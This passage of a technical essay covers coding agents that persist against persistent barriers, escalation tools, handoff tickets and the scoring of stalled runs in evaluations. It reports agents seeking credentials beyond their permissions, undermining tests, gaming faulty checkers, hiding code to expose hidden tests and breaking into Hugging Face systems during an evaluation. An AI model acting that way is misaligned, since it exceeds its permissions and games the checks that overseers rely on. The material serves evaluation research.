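| Persistent barriers (six) | A read-only file system; a missing package that the agent can't install; a sandbox that stops responding for good | Check the permitted ways round, then ask for help |
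| Verification limits (three) | Test files that the agent can't read | Save the fix and report it as unverified |
| Temporary faults (two) | A Git command that fails once; a sandbox that refuses two calls | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch (one) | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch |

An agent can't score well on this mixture of temporary faults and persistent barriers by following one fixed rule. It fails on the temporary faults if it asks for help at the first error, and on the persistent barriers if it never asks.

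Each blocker has a card that the agent never sees. It lists the errors that the blocker produces, the checks that reveal the cause, some reasonable recovery attempts and the outside help that would restore progress. Fixed rules compare every tool call and reply with the card to find *t*\*, the step at which the evidence becomes sufficient:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \ell_t \ge k,\ d_t = 1,\ r_t = 1\}$$

Here *ℓ* is the length of the longest streak of matching failures so far, and *k* is the length the card requires. The value of *d* becomes 1 once the agent has seen evidence of the cause, and *r* becomes 1 once any required recovery attempt has failed. For a read-only file system, a single explicit error is enough. If the source folder belongs to the administrator account, the agent must see a refused edit and either check who owns the folder or fail to change its permissions. For a missing package,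 the agent must see both an import and an installation fail.

A sandbox counts as dead after three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of the fault clears after two. The agent isn't told this, and a real outage could clear after ten errors. Chen and colleagues describe these thresholds as rules of the experiment, not general limits on useful retries. Reaching *t*\* also doesn't prove that no repair exists.

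Every run had a budget of 80 steps, which was ample for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it. Eight models attempted the tasks in pairs of runs, one with basic tools and one with an added tool for calling a person. Even without the added tool, an agent could stop honestly by submitting its work as unverified and explaining why. The comparison covers 9,684 complete pairs.

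### What agents do once they have the evidence

Agents usually found the obstacle but didn't stop soon afterward. With the basic tools, they collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier. Among pairs in which both runs collected sufficient evidence, agents had it after an average of 7.5 steps, then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Of these runs, 34.0% exhausted the budget, and only 20.3% ended within ten steps of *t*\*.

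The averages combine two very different groups of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 used up the budget in about nine runs out of ten, while both GPT-5.6 models always stopped by themselves. When the sandbox stopped working early in the run, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls on average. Exact repeats made up 79.3% of Kimi's calls but only 5.9% of Haiku's. A fixed rule that counts repeats would therefore have caught Kimi easily but found few repeats in Haiku's runs, although the two agents were equally stuck.

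Some agents also tried to get past the barrier in ways the task did not permit. The researchers counted a request as unsafe if the agent sought credentials outside its permissions or undermined the existing tests, even if the environment refused the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such request in 18.0% of its runs with a persistent barrier, and no other model exceeded 4.3%. All the unsafe requests detected in these runs came after *t*\*. Most of a typical run comes after that point, but if the requests had been timed at random, some would have come before it.

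Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training for completion, which rewards agents for finishing tasks and so teaches them to keep trying. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it compares finished models without varying how they were trained. Training for completion alone also doesn't explain why the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models almost never ran out of steps, since they were presumably trained to complete tasks too. The agents also faced no penalty for taking more steps in this setup, which may have encouraged them to carry on.

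### Adding an escalation tool

The added tool ends the run and files a ticket, a structured report that describes the obstacle and the help required. Its instructions tell the agent to use it for persistent infrastructure problems that it can't solve from inside the environment. In the pairs with sufficient evidence in both runs, the effects were large:

| Persistent barriers | Basic tools | With the escalation tool |
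|---|---|---|
| Step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents didn't reach the evidence any faster, so the improvement came from what they did with it. But the experiment added the tool and its instructions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The instructions alone might have changed the behavior of an agent that had never considered stopping.

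Unsafe requests may also have fallen because shorter runs leave less time to make them. They occurred in 166 runs with the basic tools and 29 with the escalation tool. That is about 1.0 such run per thousand calls after the evidence without the escalation tool, and 0.4 with it. Shorter runs therefore explain only part of the fall, unless unsafe requests tend to come late in a run, when an agent has tried everything else. In one recorded Gemini 3.5 Flash run, the first unsafe request came at step 69.

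The benefit depended heavily on the model. The limit in the next table is nearly always the 80-step budget, although the harness also stopped runs after three consecutive replies without a tool call.

| Model | Runs stopped by a limit, basic tools | Runs stopped by a limit, with the tool | Runs with a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
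| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Even the GPT-5.6 models, which had no exhausted runs, stopped sooner. Terra's further calls fell from 10.4 to 1.6 per run. The smaller Qwen model mostly ignored the tool and submitted its work as unverified, which is honest but doesn't give the recipient a specific request for help.

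Agents also hardly used the tool when a package was missing, filing only two tickets in 264 such runs. This may be because a missing package leaves more to try than a locked folder does, such as writing a substitute. The tool also did not help with tasks where the bug was already absent. About 11% of those runs ended correctly with or without it, since an agent first has to notice that there is nothing to fix.

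### Independent tests of a way out

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) offered agents a similar exit from a different kind of impossible task. It altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. Agents were told to follow the specification, so any run that passed the tests must have cheated.

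In one experiment, the agent could end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the version with directly contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. The option also slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Separately, the benchmark's average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when agents could resubmit after a failure, which gives some support to the idea that persistence leads to shortcuts.

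*ImpossibleBench* measures only whether the tests pass. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises it for grouping honest failures with deliberate stops and never recording a stop as an outcome. GPT-5 may have flagged most of the tasks on which it no longer cheated, or tried honestly and failed on many of them. The published rates don't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

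Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, which reject some valid solutions or contain wrong data, and recorded any reports of the faults. One version of the setup added a tool for reporting the fault, another added a written policy against gaming the tests, and a third added both. Each version had 360 runs.

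| Version | Runs that gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never gamed the tests. With the tool alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash gamed them more often than with neither. Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. They did not use it as an excuse to give up. They identified the real fault in 153 of 154 reports, and the share of problems they solved did not fall.

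Gomez also found the gap between noticing a problem and acting on it that appears in ImpasseBench. A monitor found a concern about the checker in the agents' visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but agents mentioned one in their submitted solution in only 11.8%. These results come from only nine problems, and the prompt told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. As in ImpasseBench, the design doesn't separate the effect of offering a new option from the effect of telling agents to take it.

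The lack of a safe way to stop may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gomez, some of the tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. OpenAI's analysis lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

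### Handing over too early

An agent that can hand over to a person may also do so when a retry would have worked. One of ImpasseBench's temporary faults makes the sandbox reject two calls and then recover. With the escalation tool, nine GPT-5.6 Terra runs and one Kimi run handed over during this fault without having written any code, and all ten failed. Terra's success rate across the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% without the tool to 63.7% with it.

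Premature handoffs explain only some of that fall, which amounts to 13 fewer successes in 204 runs. Terra lost eight of those successes with the sandbox fault, where all nine of its handoffs occurred. It lost the other five with the Git fault, where it made no handoffs, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs also played a part. Across all eight models, success with the sandbox fault fell by one percentage point, and the confidence interval includes zero.

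In all ten cases, the agent first met the fault while using the file editor. Terra handed over in 9 of the 15 runs in which the editor failed first and in none of the 87 in which a shell command failed first. An agent may take an editor error to mean that it can no longer write code at all. The fourteen Terra and Kimi runs that continued after an editor failure all produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the target tests. Ten of the fourteen never used the editor again and worked through the shell, so an instruction to retry the same tool would be too narrow. It is better to require the agent to check that the environment is still unavailable before handing over.

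A harness can also make that check itself. In a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues had the harness retry up to twice after a connection error, with a short wait before each retry. It repeated only harmless queries and otherwise ran an availability check, because repeating an edit might apply it twice. Every temporary sandbox fault cleared, but the agent had already recovered from all of them without this help, so the experiment shows no gain. Terra would have been a more informative test.

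Anyone who tunes an agent to stop sooner should therefore measure both errors. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. To get credit for abstaining, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification, not silently halt halfway through. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, uses a measure called Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of real obstacles that the agent asks about. An agent that asks about everything would have high recall but poor precision. Suppose an agent faces ten obstacles across a set of tasks and asks eight questions, six of which each address a different obstacle. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its Ask-F1 is 67%.

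### A reminder from the harness

For models that ignore the escalation tool, the harness can show them the evidence for escalating. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder-30B on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, none of which they had used to develop the method. Both versions of the harness offered the escalation tool, and one also had a rule-based monitor that looked for patterns such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change, all involving the same path.

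When a pattern was complete, the harness added a message that listed these observations and asked the agent to consider what work was still possible. It also provided a ticket template with the errors and attempts already filled in. The message said that the records did not prove every recovery method had failed, and the agent was free to carry on. If the agent handed over, a script removed the blocker, at most once per run, and the agent continued with its saved changes, its history and the rest of its 80 steps.

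| Blocker (102 pairs each) | Handoffs, without and with the reminder | Tasks solved, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file system | 2, 14 | 0, 7 |
| Full file system | 3, 14 | 1, 9 |
| Source files not writable | 4, 79 | 2, 43 |
| Source files not readable | 12, 51 | 4, 26 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62, 59 | 32, 26 |
| All five | 16.3%, 42.5% | 7.6%, 21.8% |

With the reminder, success after the environment was repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8% because more runs handed over. The success rate among runs that handed over changed little, from 47% without the reminder to 51% with it. The same model solved about half of its tasks when there was no blocker, so repairing the environment promptly seems to recover most of the success lost to the blocker.

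The monitor never sent reminders about connection errors, the last blocker in the table, because such errors don't show whether an outage will continue. That row is an accidental control, so the small differences in it must be due to chance, and they show roughly how much the results vary from run to run.

On 149 tasks without a blocker, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time with the reminder disabled and 49.0% with it enabled. The criterion set before the experiment required evidence that the reminder lowered success by less than three percentage points. The result did not meet this criterion, because the data are consistent with a loss of up to 10.7 points. But no reminder appeared in any of these runs, so the reminder can't have caused the difference. The runs are more useful for estimating how often the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor raised none in 149 healthy runs, which puts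 its false-alarm rate on such tasks below about 2%.

The script also repaired the environment whatever the ticket contained. Only 108 of the 217 handoffs with the reminder, and none of the 83 without it, met a stricter standard that required a supported diagnosis and an accurate ticket. A person who had to work from the ticket might have rescued fewer runs.

### What a handoff report needs

The person who receives a ticket should be able to act on it without reading the whole run. Chen and colleagues looked for four pieces of information:

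- **The blocker:** the operation that failed, the file or service involved, and the error.
- **Progress:** what the agent has done, what remains, and what it has tested.
- **The request:** the help needed and its scope.
- **The resume condition:** an observable sign that work can continue.

GPT-5.6 Terra rated 74.1% of 3,149 tickets from runs with persistent barriers as sufficient for the recipient to begin, and the rest as only partly sufficient. Nearly all tickets fully specified the blocker, the request and the resume condition. The description of progress was incomplete in 35.7% of tickets, including 97.3% of those rated partly sufficient. Models that filed tickets more often did not necessarily write better ones. Kimi filed a ticket in 82.0% of its runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient, compared with 86.9% for the smaller Qwen model, which rarely filed one.

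These ratings come from a single automatic judge, and the researchers did not measure how well its ratings agree with people's. It also rated tickets from its own model highest, at 92.1%, although it was not told which model had written them. The judge saw only the task and the ticket, so it could rate whether the information was present but not whether it was true.

In one recorded case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library that analyses database queries, but the administrator account owned the source folder. The agent had enough evidence to file a ticket at step 12 but filed it at step 43, after 30 more tool calls.

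| Field | What the agent reported | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | File system | Send it to whoever runs the test machines |
| Summary | The folder is read-only and belongs to the administrator | Look up the folder's owner to confirm |
| Evidence | The error messages it had received | Compare them with the log |
| Attempts | It tried to change the permissions, and the system refused | Skip this step |
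| Blocked by | It has no way to gain the necessary rights | See why the agent could not continue alone |
| Requested action | Let the agent's user account write to the source code | Decide whether to allow it |
| Resume condition | The agent's account can write to the folder and its files | Test this before restarting |

The operator should first find out whether somebody locked the folder deliberately. If the restriction is a mistake, the operator can give the agent's account access to that one folder, which is much safer than giving it administrator rights. Creating and deleting a small file from that account would then confirm the resume condition. None of this happened in the experiment, because the run ended with the ticket.

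None of the seven fields covers progress. An eighth could, and the agent in this case might write: "I have found the faulty function, but I have not changed any source files or tested a fix." The operator would then know that there are no half-finished edits to preserve. Chen and colleagues recommend asking explicitly about saved changes, unfinished work and the state of testing.

An experiment on interrupted runs gives an idea of what missing progress costs. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped a Qwen agent at 181 points in its work, such as just after its first edit, and had another agent take over. The successor always received the same files, with one of four kinds of history. When the successor was the same Qwen model, the results were:

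| What the successor received | Median actions and replies | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| The full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| A free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Notes in a fixed format | 55 | 50.8% |

Notes on the earlier work saved the successor model almost half the effort, because it did not have to rediscover what had changed and which tests had failed. Two other successor models also saved effort, but the gain in solved tasks was smaller and less consistent. The full log saved the most steps, but its median opening prompt was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the notes, and a person is even less likely than a successor model to read all of it.

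The finding that the full log helps seems to conflict with the AgentRewind experiments, in which agents did worse when a failed attempt stayed in their history. One likely reason is that KC and Budathoki interrupted runs at routine points, many before anything had gone wrong. They also told successors to treat the history as evidence to check. Their successors were models, so the numbers don't transfer directly to people, but a person taking over also has to find out what the agent changed.

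### Who answers, and how long the run waits

Each ticket needs someone responsible for it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, sends each escalation to an appropriate person or group. For smaller questions, the agent can offer a set of answers and name a default that applies if nobody replies in time. For example, if a customer with two orders asks to cancel "the order", the agent could ask a colleague which one is meant. A default is reasonable for choices that are easy to undo, but not for permissions, because silence would then count as approval.

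Each handoff takes up a reviewer's time and makes the run wait. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models these as a fixed cost per review and a cost of delay that rises ever faster as the queue grows. The queue itself follows simple arithmetic, which *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses to simulate a software team:

$$Q_t = \max(0,\ Q_{t-1} + A_t - R_t)$$

*Q* is the number of escalations waiting at the end of period *t*, *A* is the number of new ones and *R* is the number that people can resolve. If agents make 60 escalations a day and people can resolve 50, an empty queue grows to 50 in five days, and a new escalation then waits a full day. Preventing ten premature escalations a day would stop the queue from growing. Grouping escalations by cause may help even more, since one full disk can block dozens of runs but needs only one repair.

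*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the time zone for a sales report. It can search the records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

Searching becomes less promising with each failure, just as repeated calls to a stronger model do. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

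$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

The same formula applies to retrying a faulty sandbox, so a developer can use data from past outages to choose the number of retries.

When to ask depends on the agent's other work as well as its uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while it continues. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person then doesn't have to reply, though the notification has already interrupted them. The best question to answer next depends on the others in the queue, so no score that each agent computes separately can give the ideal order.

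Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much any two tasks delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases, their policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible one, and 18% to 31% less than three common rules. In the model, people always answer correctly and the probabilities are known, so the policy's real advantage is uncertain.

Waiting can also make the problem harder to fix. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a request exceeded the agent's abilities, human workers could on average make up for its limits, though this took extra time. They were much less effective when a monitoring system called them in because the customer was already frustrated. A coding task has no customer in the chat, but other people may be changing the same code while the run waits.

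The harness therefore has to save enough for the run to resume after an hour or a weekend, including at least the edited files, the history, the ticket and the remaining budget. If the files exist only inside a container, the harness has to save them before shutting the container down. It should also stop counting time while the run waits. As with a rewind, the saved state may no longer be usable when the run resumes, so the harness should test the resume condition again just before it restarts the agent, even if the operator has already tested it.

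## Scoring stalled runs in an evaluation

A stalled run leaves the evaluator with no submission to grade. Evaluators can reasonably score it in several ways, and the choice can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose that, on the same 100 tasks, system A solves 50, gets 20 wrong and stalls on 30, while system B solves 58, gets 37 wrong and stalls on 5. If stalls count as failures, B leads by 58% to 50%. If stalls are excluded, A leads by 71.4% (50 of 70) to 61.1% (58 of 95).

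### The scoring choices

| What the evaluator does with stalled runs | Question this answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | How often does the system deliver a correct result within the budget? | 50% | 58% |
| Excludes them | When the system submits, how often is it right? | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Reports them as a separate outcome | In what ways does the system fail? | 50 solved, 20 wrong, 30 stalled | 58 solved, 37 wrong, 5 stalled |
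| Grades the work left at the cutoff | Did the system leave a working result, submitted or not? | 54% | 58% |
| Gives partial credit | How much of the work did the system do? | 75% | 79% |
| Sends them to a reviewer | Did the automatic grading miss a success? | 53% | 59% |
| Counts assisted success | What can the system do with this particular help? | 68% | 61% |

Each of the last four rows depends on an assumption as well as the counts. In row order, the assumptions are that four of A's stalled runs and none of B's left a working patch; that unsolved runs met half of their task's requirements on average; that a reviewer found three missed successes for A and one for B; and that an oracle rescued 18 of A's stalled runs and 3 of B's.

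Counting stalls as failures gives the best headline figure for a benchmark with a fixed budget, because a stalled run leaves the user's task undone. The second row is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. A's users receive 20 wrong results and B's receive 37, a difference that may matter more than B's eight extra successes. But 71.4% is the accuracy of only the runs A submitted, so readers also need to know that A submitted only 70 times.

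An evaluation should count handoffs separately, because a handoff can be the correct ending when the agent cannot complete the task from inside its environment, as in ImpasseBench.

### What exclusion assumes

Suppose *s* is the number of tasks solved, *u* the number of stalled runs, *n* the number of tasks, and *q* the share of stalled runs that would have succeeded if the agent had carried on. The success rate without stalls would then be

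$$p = \frac{s + qu}{n}$$

Counting stalls as failures sets *q* to 0. Excluding them gives the same result as setting *q* to the success rate on the other runs, which is 71.4% for A and 61.1% for B. That assumption is very generous to stalled runs, and the 42.5% estimate for GPT-5 in the first section also relies on it.

Without an assumption about *q*, the data give only bounds. A would have solved between 50% and 80% of the tasks, and B between 58% and 63%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the counts which system would do better without the stalls. If *q* is the same for both systems, A overtakes B only if more than 32% of stalled runs would have succeeded. The bounds also exclude sampling error, which is about ten points either way for each system with 100 tasks.

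Exclusion is biased because agents tend to stall on harder tasks. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard, and the runs divide up like this:

| | Solved | Wrong | Stalled | Success rate without the stalled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy tasks | 46 | 10 | 4 | 82.1% |
| B, easy tasks | 48 | 11 | 1 | 81.4% |
| A, hard tasks | 4 | 10 | 26 | 28.6% |
| B, hard tasks | 10 | 26 | 4 | 27.8% |

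Once the evaluator removes the stalls, the two systems score almost the same on both easy and hard tasks. A still leads by ten points overall because 80% of its remaining runs are on easy tasks, compared with 62% of B's. Reweighting the results to the original mix of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks gives 60.7% for A and 59.9% for B, which removes nearly all of A's lead. A's 60.7% is probably still too high, because the hard tasks on which it stalled may well be the hardest of the 40.

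The evaluator could instead compare the systems only on tasks where neither stalled. There would be at least 65 of these, and the mix would be the same for both systems. But the comparison would omit most of the hard tasks, and B solved more than twice as many hard tasks as A.

### When a truncated run is a censored observation

In statistics, an observation is censored when measurement stops before the event of interest occurs. If a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know only that the patients still alive survived at least five years. Similarly, if the harness cuts off a run at step 40, the evaluator knows only that the agent had not solved the task by then.

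An evaluator may treat the run this way if the question is what the agent would do with more steps, and if the reason for the cutoff had nothing to do with how the run was going. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many tasks an agent solves within 80 steps. By step 40 of 100 runs, the agent has solved 30 tasks and submitted 10 wrong answers, and 60 runs are still going. A scheduled shutdown then ends 20 of those 60 at random. In the other 40, the agent solves 16 more tasks by step 80. The best estimate applies their success rate to all 60:

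$$\frac{30}{100} + \frac{60}{100} \times \frac{16}{40} = 54\%$$

Counting the 20 interrupted runs as failures would give a success rate of 46%, which is too low. Excluding them would give 46 out of 80, or 57.5%, which is too high even though the shutdown interrupted runs at random. The agent had not solved the task within 40 steps in any of the 20, so excluding them removes slow runs but none of the quick successes.

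If every run has the same limit of 80 steps, this method adds nothing, because the share solved within 80 steps is already known and no run provides evidence about later steps. The evaluator can report the bounds or repeat some runs with a larger budget. Extending the curve by assumption is risky, because an agent in a loop may never finish. If the budget is part of the task, a run that reaches it has failed.

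Runs stopped by a stall detector don't meet the condition, because the detector selects the runs that look worst. For these runs, the random continuation test described earlier estimates *q* directly. If 9% of flagged runs would have succeeded within the normal budget, as in that example, A would score about 53% and B about 58%.

### How benchmarks and harnesses treat timeouts

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks from Datacurve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports on its results page that agent timeouts and full context windows count as failures, while provider and infrastructure errors are excluded from scoring. This is sensible because an agent that runs out of time has failed to do the work, whereas a broken server is not evidence about the agent. Timeouts caused by a slow model provider are harder to classify. Inspect's limit on working time partly solves this by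 excluding time spent waiting for the provider.

Inspect similarly scores runs that reach a limit but not runs that break with an error, unless its defaults are changed. In UK AISI's own example, an evaluation has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one grading-model verdict that the software can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two.

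Such exclusions can be hard to see. If an agent attempts a task twice and Inspect scores one attempt as correct but leaves the other unscored, the default averaging gives the task a score of 1 and reports no unscored samples. The unscored attempt appears only in the log of individual attempts.

Retries can have the same effect as exclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* warns that when only certain inputs trigger a bug, retries give those inputs extra chances to succeed. Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, gets it wrong 30% of the time and crashes its container 30% of the time. One retry after a crash raises its success rate to 52%. Unlimited retries raise it to 57%, the same as excluding the crashes. So before retrying, the evaluator should check whether the agent caused the error, as it would if it used up the container's memory.

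Hung runs need the same check. If an evaluation process dies and restarts, Inspect by default reruns the tasks that were in progress, which may hang again. A developer can stop the reruns by recording those tasks as terminated by the operator. But Inspect treats these terminations as errors, which normally get no score, so a run can be left out of the percentage even if the agent caused the hang. To keep such runs in, Inspect can also score whatever state the agent reached before the error.

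NVIDIA's evaluation software separates infrastructure errors from timeouts. After a timeout, it runs the verifier on the unfinished workspace, so the agent gets credit for a working fix it never submitted. The log should still record the missing submission, because a user waiting for the agent to finish won't know the fix is ready.

In some evaluations, a wrong answer does not end the run. In the security exercises described in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the agent could submit any number of wrong guesses, and an attempt ended only when it submitted the correct hidden string, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Every failure was therefore a cutoff, so excluding cutoffs would give a score of 100% to any agent that solved at least one task.

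METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, mainly tries to make cutoffs rare. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR runs each task six times, up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. It doesn't specify how METR scores a run that reaches the limit. A large budget can also become too small for newer models. In a reply under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, someone apparently from METR said that an earlier limit of 2 million tokens was meant to be "high enough to not be a bottleneck", but might be out of date.

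### Early stops in AdaPlanBench

The reversal between A and B is invented, but the results of a real benchmark contain one much like it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on planning 307 household tasks under hidden constraints. For example, an agent might have to remove wrinkles from a suit in a home without an iron, for a user who worries about high-heat tools. After each plan, the environment reveals constraints that the plan breaks, and the agent tries again.

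The run ends when a plan breaks no constraints, or after 20 turns. It also ends if the agent goes two turns in a row without finding a valid plan or breaking a constraint it had not yet heard about. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent is repeating known mistakes, and they count the run as a failure. On average, 17.9% of runs ended this way. Only one run in the main experiment reached the 20-turn limit, so the early stop ended almost all the runs that didn't produce a valid plan.

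A valid plan must also get good enough ratings for quality to count towards accuracy. Dividing accuracy by the share of runs with a valid plan shows what would happen if the evaluator excluded the stopped runs:

| Model | Runs that reached a valid plan | Accuracy, with stops as failures | Accuracy, without the stopped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
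| GPT-5-Nano | 67.8% | 42.4% | 62.5% |

In the published results, GPT-5-Nano and Gemini-3-Flash are tied, since each figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Excluding the stopped runs would put GPT-5-Nano more than 14 points ahead. Counting them as failures is better here because the benchmark is meant to test whether agents adapt to constraints as they learn about them. GPT-5-Nano repeated violations of household constraints it had already encountered, such as a missing tool, about once per task, more than three times the ten-model average.

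### An exclusion rule that changed an estimate sixfold

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an exclusion rule can matter, though the model cheated in these runs rather than stalling. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's success rate, and finds the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026) reported three estimates from the same runs:

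| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the cheating runs made the estimate about six times as high and left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Those tasks matter most for a model this capable because they determine where the curve falls to 50%. Excluding stalled runs could cause the same problem for a time horizon estimate if an agent stalls on most of the long tasks.

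According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a human 8 hours or more, so losing a few of these long tasks can change a time horizon much more than it would change a plain percentage. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a success is also harder to justify than including a stalled run in an upper bound, because evaluators can see how the model got its result in the cheating run, but nobody knows how the stalled run would have ended.

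### The review of WebArena-Lite runs

Automatic grading can also miss tasks that the agent completed. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people review failed runs by GPT-5.5 on 165 website tasks. The agent was limited to 15 or 25 actions and worked with or without written guidance on how to do the task. In all four settings, it kept structured notes on its progress.

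| Setting | Successes before review | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found 47 successful runs that had been scored as failures. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to the website that the final check missed, and valid results followed by a stop command that the software did not accept. The reviewers relied on the state of the website, the screenshots and the agent's answer, not on the agent's claim that it had finished.

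The review also changed the apparent effect of a larger action budget. Without guidance, raising the budget from 15 to 25 actions initially appeared to reduce successes by six, but after review the difference was only one. Grading errors could therefore make extra steps look harmful. However, each setting had only one run per task, and Gan and colleagues caution against comparing the two budgets directly.

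Reviewers separately flagged runs in which the agent completed the task before it stopped. In one, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had the answer, about 3 hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then issued a series of invalid final commands. The reviewer has to check whether the completed state lasted and whether the agent gave the required answer. If both are true, the grader was wrong to fail the run. If the agent went on to spoil its own work, the run did fail, but because the agent didn't stop in time, not because it couldn't do the task.

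Some runs that use up the budget never complete the task. In the setting with 25 actions and guidance, 102 runs still counted as failures after review. Some form of repetition was the main cause in 44 of them, including 32 in which the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. The reviewers could analyse the progress of 40 failures that had used all 25 actions. Eight of these had met at least 80% of the task's requirements at some point, but none had met them all.

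### Partial credit for unfinished work

Gan and colleagues measured progress by dividing each task into requirements that a reviewer could check, with equal weights in most cases:

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{requirements verified after step } t}{\text{all requirements}}$$

The 40 failures had an average peak of 56.2%. The peak can be higher than the value at the cutoff because an agent can undo its own work. Suppose it fixes the date bug at step 20, fails to notice, and breaks the function again at step 30. A score based on the peak gives full credit for a fix that no user would receive. The value at the cutoff is better for judging the result, while the peak is useful for checking whether the agent has trouble stopping.

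Equal weights can also give easy steps too much credit. According to the agent's own notes, its first two actions achieved 43% of the task on average. Much of this was probably navigation, such as opening the right page, so an agent could earn a respectable partial score without changing anything the user cares about.

Partial credit should apply to wrong submissions as well as stalled runs. If unsolved runs meet half of their requirements on average, A leads 65% to 60.5% when only stalled runs get partial credit. B leads 79% to 75% when all unsolved runs get it, because many of B's wrong submissions also contain useful work.

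### Reviewer bias

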